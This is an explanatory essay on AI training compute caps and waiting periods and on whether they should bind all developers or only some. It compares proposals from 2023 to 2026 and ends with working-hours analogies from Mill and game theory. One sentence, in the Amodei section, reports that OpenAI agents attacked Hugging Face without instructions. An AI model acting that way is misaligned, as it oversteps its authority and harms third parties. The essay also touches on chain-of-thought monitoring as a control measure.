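# Should limits on AI training compute or training time apply to every developer or only to some?

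## What would a cap limit, and what does it mean to cover everyone?

A limit on AI training restricts how much computing power or time a developer may use to make a new AI model. People who favour such limits mostly fear that companies will build very capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. They focus on computing power because progress has depended heavily on it. More computing power, along with more data and electricity, has consistently produced better models, according to *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A rule must specify what it measures and whom it binds. These choices interact because a limit on training days and a limit on arithmetic operations affect quite different companies, even when each applies to everyone.

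### Chips, time and compute

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. A training run sets these numbers. The computer makes predictions on a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This definition covers pre-training, the long first stage on broad data, and the stages that follow: fine-tuning, which adapts the model with a smaller and more specialised dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the score for each attempt guides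 the adjustments.

Developers train AI models on specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, linking thousands of them into a cluster. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works.

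The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the formula:

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

The share achieved is always well below 100%, since chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, or about 10^15. Take a developer with 100,000 of them that achieves 40% of the peak and trains for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds:

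100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a law limits every training run to 45 days. This developer's total falls by half, to about 1.6 × 10^26, but a rival with 200,000 chips can still reach 3 × 10^26 in that time. A laboratory with 1,000 chips faces the same time limit and reaches only 1.6 × 10^24, about 200 times less than the rival. A training-hours cap on its own therefore favours whoever owns the largest cluster and gives everyone else a reason to buy more chips.

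Under a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP, by contrast, the cluster of 100,000 chips must stop after 29 days and the cluster of 200,000 after half that time. The extra chips let a developer finish sooner but not train a larger model. Because the formula multiplies training time by cluster size, a law that fixed both would have much the same effect as a compute cap.

Developers can also estimate compute from the design of the model. For a typical large language model, compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text in the training data. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer knows both numbers before training begins, so a regulator can ask for them in time to refuse permission.

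### Caps, thresholds and waiting periods

A cap prohibits any training run above a stated level, whereas a threshold only marks the level at which other duties begin. The compute figures in EU and Californian law are thresholds, so they don't limit how large a model anyone may train. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers above 10^26 FLOP to write safety frameworks and report incidents.

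Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defends the threshold as a first filter, comparable to the weight limits that sort vehicles into classes. He argues that compute tracks risk only roughly, but well enough to identify the models that deserve a closer look. That defence does not apply to a cap, which would use this rough measure to decide whether a model may be trained, with no closer look afterwards. Scher and colleagues accept this difficulty and would rather limit what a model can do, but they see compute as the available proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

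A limit that a proposal calls a "threshold" can be a cap. Scher and colleagues set a "Strict Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, which is a cap because no training run may exceed it. Their "Monitored Threshold" of 10^22 FLOP is a true threshold, above which a developer must report its plans and obtain approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly divides the figures in existing proposals into levels above which training is prohibited and levels above which it is subject to licensing or monitoring.

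A waiting period makes a developer hold off for a set time, for instance before using a new model to help build its successor, but doesn't limit the eventual size of a run. The draft treaty's rules for its monitored band are similar. Inspectors must approve a run in writing before it starts, and a technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe, though neither step has a fixed length. A 60-day wait doesn't change developers' relative positions if it applies to all of them, but a developer outside the rule gains 60 days on the others.

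### Which operations count

The effect of a 10^26 FLOP cap depends on which compute counts toward the total. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.4 × 10^26 exceeds the cap, but the developer still complies if the law counts only pre-training or treats each stage as a separate run.

Heim recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, because customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and recalculating the total each time would be a burden. He estimated that the gains from later enhancements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and wanted regulators to allow for that when they set the threshold. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of SB 53, California has since adopted a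 broader count that includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commission also wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning only above 15% of the original compute, whether it happens all at once or in stages. They derive the figure from a scaling law, a formula that links a model's compute to its error. Error in the underlying data varies by about 1%, so they look for a 2% fall in error, which is large enough not to be noise. Under the formula, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they round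 up to 15%. The proposal's weak point, which they concede, is that a certain fine-tuning method has produced drastic improvements on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

A cap is harder to apply to models that already exist, many of which exceed 10^24 FLOP. If a cap at that level counted their past training, nobody could lawfully train them any further. If it didn't, their owners would begin with a large amount of training that was exempt from the cap. Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of any model that predates the treaty.

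In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related forms of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to about ten times. The Commission counts the compute that generates the student's private training data but not the compute that trained the teacher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*) would count the compute that trained the teacher, as would Anthony Aguirre in his proposal for a compute cap (Keep the Future Human, *Appendixes*). The choice matters most when a cap exempts some developers, because an exempt developer could train a teacher of any size and a capped developer could distil it. Under the Commission's method, the student would then count as a model trained with modest compute.

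A developer might also split one large run into parts to stay under a cap. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares splitting a run across several data centres or cloud providers to "structuring" in finance, where a customer breaks up a payment to keep each piece below the reporting threshold. Casper and colleagues would treat formally partnered firms as a single developer, so that two companies cannot each claim half of a project. The EU's rule of thumb, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* summarises it, is that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. A cap on a developer's total training compute for the year would remove much of the incentive to split runs. It would also count failed experiments, which the Commission leaves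 out.

Compute estimates are also inexact. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, which does little harm when crossing a threshold only means more paperwork. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same error would mean that a run declared at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could have broken the law.

Even a full count of training compute omits inference, the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Proposals differ on whether to include it, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can often manage with about a hundredth of the training compute. A cap on training alone would not prevent this.

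### How many developers a universal cap would touch

A universal cap is one that no developer may exceed, whether or not they have the means to. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs around 100 million dollars. They found fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, though many companies do not publish their figures. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an undated briefing on SB 53, found three models above 10^26 FLOP from companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue. The number has probably grown since, and a lower cap would limit many more developers. The training times below assume H100 chips running at 40% of their peak performance.

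| Ceiling | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours | Scher and colleagues: 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 3 days | Pistillo and Villalobos: about 20 at the end of 2024 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 29 days | United States Studies Centre: 3, from large companies only |

The objection that a universal cap would burden start-ups and universities is weak if the cap is 10^26 FLOP, because almost none of them could reach it. It is a real objection at 10^24 FLOP, which a laboratory with 1,000 chips would reach within a month. Exempting small developers from a high cap would make almost no difference at first. The exemption would start to matter when chips became cheap enough, or a small company rich enough, for an exempt developer to pass the level at which its larger competitors had to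 stop. A universal cap on training hours would stop even a student with eight chips on day 46.

### Four ways to cover only some developers

A cap is partial when some developers may lawfully exceed it. The exemption can depend on a developer's size, its country, the purpose of its model, or whether it has agreed to the cap.

A developer's size can mean its revenue, spending or number of chips. SB 53 uses revenue for its upper tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law defines "large frontier developers" as those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars and directs its compliance demands mainly at them. The law imposes duties rather than a cap, but a cap could use the same threshold. However, an exemption based on revenue would also exempt a young company that has small sales but enough money from investors to afford an enormous training run.

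An exemption by purpose depends on what the model is for. The draft treaty would let its technical body authorise runs above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the body considers safe. Somebody then has to judge whether a model serves the stated purpose, which is easier for a system built to read X-rays than for a general one used by a hospital. A rule can also be stricter for some purposes. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

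A national cap can apply to developers outside the country, because a government can reach a developer through its customers or hardware as well as its headquarters. Aguirre's version of an American pause would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there, so a foreign developer might well fall under it. An agreement between states binds all developers within their jurisdiction, including any that object, but leaves out developers elsewhere unless the members can put pressure on them. The draft treaty would do this by denying advanced chips to countries that don't join.

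A cap by consent binds only the developers that agree to it. A company can refuse without breaking the law, and may be free to withdraw after signing. Consent can also depend on what others do. For example, Aguirre would have the United States pause first and warn other countries that it may resume if they do not take similar steps.

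## What caps and speed limits have been proposed, and whom would each cover?

Proposals to limit AI training began in 2023 with calls to stop it. By late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that a limit would bind, had published their own proposals to let training continue at a slower pace. Some proposals limit compute, others require developers to wait, and others limit what a model can do.

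### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept training throughout the pause, so in practice it would have held back only the leaders.

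Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this far too weak. In *Time* magazine that month, he called for a worldwide cap on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted the cap lowered over time, because better algorithms can produce more capable systems with the same compute.

*Taking Control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, also proposed a global compute cap, but would let one internationally governed laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, train above it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. One objection was that a model nobody can control is no safer in an international laboratory than in a private one.

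*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and colleagues, proposed measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. The measures included limits on compute and bans on certain AI abilities, such as improving other AI systems. National regulators would first license developers, and an international agreement would follow.

### Compute caps a thousandfold apart

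Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed two caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No developer could use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model or more than 10^20 operations per second to run one. The second cap equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre exempts no developer for being small, but 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performance would take almost 80 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while 100,000 would take about nine and a half months. The United States would enforce the caps first, on every company within its reach, and other countries would join by agreement.

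The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also from 2025, sets its cap a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. That cap would bind ordinary technology companies and well-funded universities as well as frontier developers. It would cover all training runs in the member states, whoever conducts them, except those the treaty's technical body authorises.

Because enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are, the treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. At 40% of their peak, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a training run requires approval, and five years to reach 10^24. One small unmonitored cluster would therefore pose little danger to the cap, but a group of owners who secretly pooled their chips would endanger it.

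### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask any company to slow down. The statement therefore sets no limit and names no enforcer, and only its aim of pacing "frontier-wide progress" implies whom it would cover. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the laboratories want rules that hold every company to the same standard at the same time.

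In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and for outside evaluators to confirm it. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so.

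His plan has three steps, and each covers a different group:

- Frontier companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic promised this on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
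- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The limit on the rate of progress belongs to the second step, so at first it would exempt developers in some countries. Amodei would rely on export controls to keep China from overtaking in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily. He did not specify a rate.

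The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responded to the July statement with a plan to limit what companies use their resources for. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first defining thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous research. The company could instead use them to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster. It could still use all its chips, so the plan caps neither compute nor training time.

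Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and most of their 23 recommendations are preparatory. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, because a government cannot act on a threshold without knowing who has crossed it. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a bill they discuss, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models used internally.

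Two of their criteria for any intervention concern coverage. A policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries, and it should not create a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. The first criterion is hard to meet with incentives. If one company can decline an incentive and continue the risky research, a cautious company that accepts it may fall behind.

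### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build the next generation of models. Amodei thinks no company should attempt "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

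The speed limit described in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is a waiting period. Congress would bar a new model from helping to build its successor for 60 to 90 days so that people could study the new model, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a shorter wait to itself. Any model it trains that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before working on future models, though it may do safety research immediately.

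The effect of a 90-day wait depends on how quickly a developer builds each model. Suppose the developer cannot start on the next model until the newest one is available to help. If a model takes 180 days to build, the wait stretches the cycle to 270 days, and the developer completes two-thirds as many models. If automation cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait stretches the cycle to 120 days and reduces the pace from twelve models a year to three. The wait restrains development more as development gets faster, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The real delay would be shorter because employees and older models can work on the successor in the meantime.

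Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, considers the waiting periods too short. He says the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). The waits do leave room for acceleration. Even if building a model took no time, a developer could complete at most six generations a year under a 60-day wait and four under a 90-day wait, but a company that now produces two a year could still triple its pace under the shorter wait. The wait also does not limit how much more capable each generation is than the last. An agency could use its power to extend the wait to reduce the number of generations allowed per year, so much depends on how willing it is to do so.

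Coverage depends on the phrase "advances the frontier". If Congress copied it from Anthropic's rule, and the frontier meant the best model in the industry, the wait would apply only to the leading company. A company in second place could use its new model immediately, as long as that model did not overtake the leader's. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's estimate that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of a lead. A law could avoid this by applying the wait to every new model above a fixed level of compute or ability. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to rules that cover only frontier laboratories for a different reason. He says the established companies can afford the lawyers and will write the rules to keep others out.

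Some developers could also face stricter limits under state law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal bill should primarily be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Under that approach, California could impose a longer wait than federal law does on developers under its jurisdiction.

### Approval for each model, or a ban

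Amodei's law would also require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed column. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block any of these steps if it found the risk unacceptable, after a defined administrative process. Under the pacing principle, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. These rules would limit the gap between what a model can do and what its developer can show to be safe, so a developer with modest compute and poor safeguards could fail even if a larger one passed.

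Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that case-by-case regulation cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. According to Common Dreams' account of their essay, they fear that companies would continue as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The objection is strongest where an official must decide before training, because there is no finished model to test. It also applies to the draft treaty, whose inspectors approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP one at a time. It is a weaker objection there, because the treaty's fixed cap still holds if an inspector makes a mistake, and runs of that size are small by the standards of 2026. Amodei's plan, by contrast, allows approval of even the most capable models, where a mistake would do the most harm.

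Enforcement is the other weak point. Mowshowitz supports the risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also reports that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in Congress. According to Common Dreams, he observed that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models.

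The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, according to Common Dreams. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The act would cover developers of any size under US jurisdiction, and the federal government would enforce it. To apply the capability ban before a model exists, regulators would need a proxy such as compute, or would have to approve models one by one.

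Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on who pauses, since it would no longer apply if China and every other relevant country paused too. Mowshowitz therefore asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If so, he and the advocates of a pause disagree largely about whether universal coverage is possible; otherwise, wider coverage would not settle their disagreement.

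### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, a week before Amodei's second essay, Pachocki proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains his argument and the company's own scores, which it had previously kept secret. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, researchers use text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each correct token:

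log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of the text, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability sets a minimum perplexity.

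GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 had one of about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

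OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers commit to a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. The proposal also leaves open who would verify that a developer had made a sufficient advance, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The limit would bind only the frontier developers that agreed to it.

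One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that it still holds when algorithms improve. A developer that learned to get the same result from a tenth of the compute could build a much better model under a compute cap, but a perplexity limit would stop it at the same score as before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. A small laboratory with an efficient method could reach a perplexity limit before a large one that uses its chips inefficiently. Regulators could not identify the small laboratory from its electricity use or chip purchases, so they would have to test models from many more developers.

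The greatest weakness of a limit on perplexity is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Reasoning models are far more capable than their base models, but chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. Scores have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrain recent progress more.

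Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently and a longer token is usually harder to predict than a shorter one. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting the error per byte of text, which does not depend on how a developer divides the text. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI gave it access to the test set, which is OpenAI's internal code. A common limit would need a test text that every developer could use and none had trained on, perhaps held by an outside body.

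It is also uncertain how closely the score tracks danger. Mowshowitz accepts that better scores and new abilities arrived together, but doubts that this shows how much one caused the other, since everything in AI has been improving at once. Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Because some text is unpredictable, no model's score can fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that near the floor a small improvement in the score will correspond to a large gain in intelligence, so successive limits would have to be closer and closer together. A workable limit would also need the "other measurements" that his proposal allows for besides perplexity.

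### A limit relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into company policy on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles. Developers should have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before moving past each successive capability threshold, as measured by perplexity and other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor its models.

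The other principle is a ceiling on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. It would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals are exactly what its makers intended, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The ceiling could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The proposal still lacks a scale for measuring intelligence. Perplexity compares one model with another, so a limit relative to people would need another measure that applies to both people and models.

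Altman and Brockman want every frontier laboratory to accept the commitment. They write that shared standards are essential so that more careful developers do not suffer for their caution. But they name no body to enforce the standards and no consequence for a company that refuses, so the cap would be voluntary.

### The proposals compared

None of these proposals sets a maximum number of hours or days for training. The 2023 pause and Amodei's waiting period would make a developer wait, then let it train for as long as it likes. Aguirre would limit the operations per second a developer may use to run a model and the total operations it may use to train one.

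| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Whom it binds | Exemptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Capability, for a time | Nothing above GPT-4 for at least six months | All laboratories | None | Companies, or failing that governments |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Compute | A ceiling that falls over time | Everyone | None, even for governments | States |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Compute | One global ceiling | Everyone | An international consortium | International agreement |
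| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Compute and capability | No superintelligence for 20 years | Everyone | Licence holders, within limits | National regulators first |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Compute | 10^27 FLOP to train, 10^20 per second to run | Companies within US reach, then other countries | None by size | US government first |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Compute | 10^24 FLOP; approval above 10^22 | Everyone in member states | Authorised uses, such as medicine | International technical body |
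| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None | The whole frontier, by implication | Not specified | None yet |
| Sanders–Casar Act, September 2026 | Capability; also pauses advanced development | Human intellectual ability; pause lasts until federal rules exist | Developers under US law | None reported | US government |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Rate of progress | No figure | Frontier companies in democracies, later other countries | Developers behind the frontier | Governments, with embedded evaluators |
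| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | Time | 60 to 90 days between generations | US frontier developers | Safety work, in Anthropic's own version | A qualified agency |
| Amodei, November 2026: approval | Capability and safeguards | Unacceptable risk, case by case | US frontier developers | Developers behind the frontier | Government, with licensed testers |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Capability, through perplexity | No figure | Frontier developers that agree | Those that refuse | None named |
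| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Capability relative to people | No figure | Frontier developers that agree | Those that refuse | None named |
| Fist and colleagues, 2026 | Use of resources | Thresholds still to be set | AI companies past a threshold | Less risky research | Government, through incentives |

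## How can one person's voluntary long hours put pressure on others?

Several AI leaders want limits that apply to their rivals too, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. People have used the same reasoning for much longer in arguments about working hours, to explain how workers who would all prefer a shorter day can end up working a long one.

### Mill's nine-hour day

The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill described this pressure in *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848. He imagined factory workers who work ten hours a day and would all prefer nine, and he supposed that if they all worked nine, they would earn as much as they do for ten, or nearly as much. But a man who left after nine hours while the others worked ten would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages, so nobody has a reason to be the first to leave.

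An agreement among workers to shorten their hours would be fragile. Suppose that a ten-hour day pays 36 pence. If everyone switches to nine hours and the daily wage stays the same, the hourly rate rises from 3.6 pence to 4, and a worker who stays for a tenth hour earns 40 pence. He gains most if all the others keep to nine hours. But as others copy him, the wage for a ten-hour day falls back to 36 pence, and everyone ends up working ten hours for the same pay they could have had for nine.

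Mill thought that if a large majority kept to nine hours, the rest could work ten without harming anyone. He thought the best outcome would be a custom of short hours that people were free to depart from, but he doubted that it would last, because so many workers would probably want the extra pay that the others would soon have to work longer too. A law could then give workers the short hours they wanted by assuring each of them that his competitors would stop at the same time.

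The argument depends on wages staying about the same when hours fall. If a shorter day raised the price of cloth and buyers turned to other suppliers, the workers would gain less from it. Mill called this a question of fact to settle case by case, and he did not recommend a nine-hour law for Britain in his day.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill applied similar reasoning to a shared day of rest. He opposed laws that force one person's religion on another, but he accepted that the law might suspend the larger industries one day a week, because people who work that day may make it necessary for others to work too. He agreed with workers who feared that if everyone worked on Sundays, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. But he would let a small number work to provide other people's recreation, because they would earn proportionally more while most businesses were shut, could choose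 a different occupation, and could have another day off by custom.

Mill did not think pressure from a harder-working rival was enough to justify a law, however. Whoever wins a place in an overcrowded profession or does well in a competitive examination gains at the expense of those who fail, and Mill thought society should protect the losers only from force, fraud or treachery. The nine-hour day is different because the workers under the limit want it, including those who would profit from breaking it. A candidate who would rather compete without a limit has not agreed to one, so Mill's argument gives much weaker grounds for restricting him.

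### A promotion contest in numbers

Mill's workers lose because the hourly wage falls. Competing for a reward that depends on rank can also leave people worse off, even if wages don't change. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good at their jobs and both work 40 hours a week. At the end of the year, their employer will give one of them a promotion worth £20,000. Whoever works longer will get it, and if they work the same hours, the employer will toss a coin. Each would give up £4,000 to avoid working an extra ten hours a week for the year. The table shows what each can expect to gain, after subtracting £4,000 if they work the extra hours.

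| | Ben works 40 hours | Ben works 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anna works 40 hours | Anna £10,000, Ben £10,000 | Anna £0, Ben £16,000 |
| Anna works 50 hours | Anna £16,000, Ben £0 | Anna £6,000, Ben £6,000 |

Anna does better working 50 hours whatever Ben does. If he works 40, she gets £16,000 instead of £10,000, and if he works 50, she gets £6,000 instead of nothing. Ben faces the same choice, so both work 50 hours. Each still has an even chance of promotion but is £4,000 worse off than if both had worked 40. The contest could continue, and if both go on to work 60 hours, each can expect only £2,000.

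A 40-hour limit on both Anna and Ben restores the £10,000 to each of them. If the limit applies only to Anna, Ben can secure the promotion by working 41 hours. The extra hour a week costs him £400, and Anna cannot match his hours.

The contest also depends on the size of the prize. Suppose that the promotion were worth only £6,000 and the only way to work longer were an extra ten-hour shift each week. Working the shift when a colleague did not would bring £6,000 − £4,000 = £2,000, which is less than the £3,000 that each can expect when both stay at 40 hours, so neither would start the contest. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman proposed in 2001 that the size of the prize helps to explain why Americans work longer than Germans. Their idea, as summarised in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019), is that Americans have more to gain from a promotion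 because pay is more unequal in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their taxes, unions and labour laws, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap comes from competition.

The economist Robert Frank has long argued that people also compete for rank outside the workplace, through what they buy. Parents may work longer to afford a house near a good school, but they are bidding against other parents who have done the same, and the school has no more places than before.

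### Akerlof's rat race

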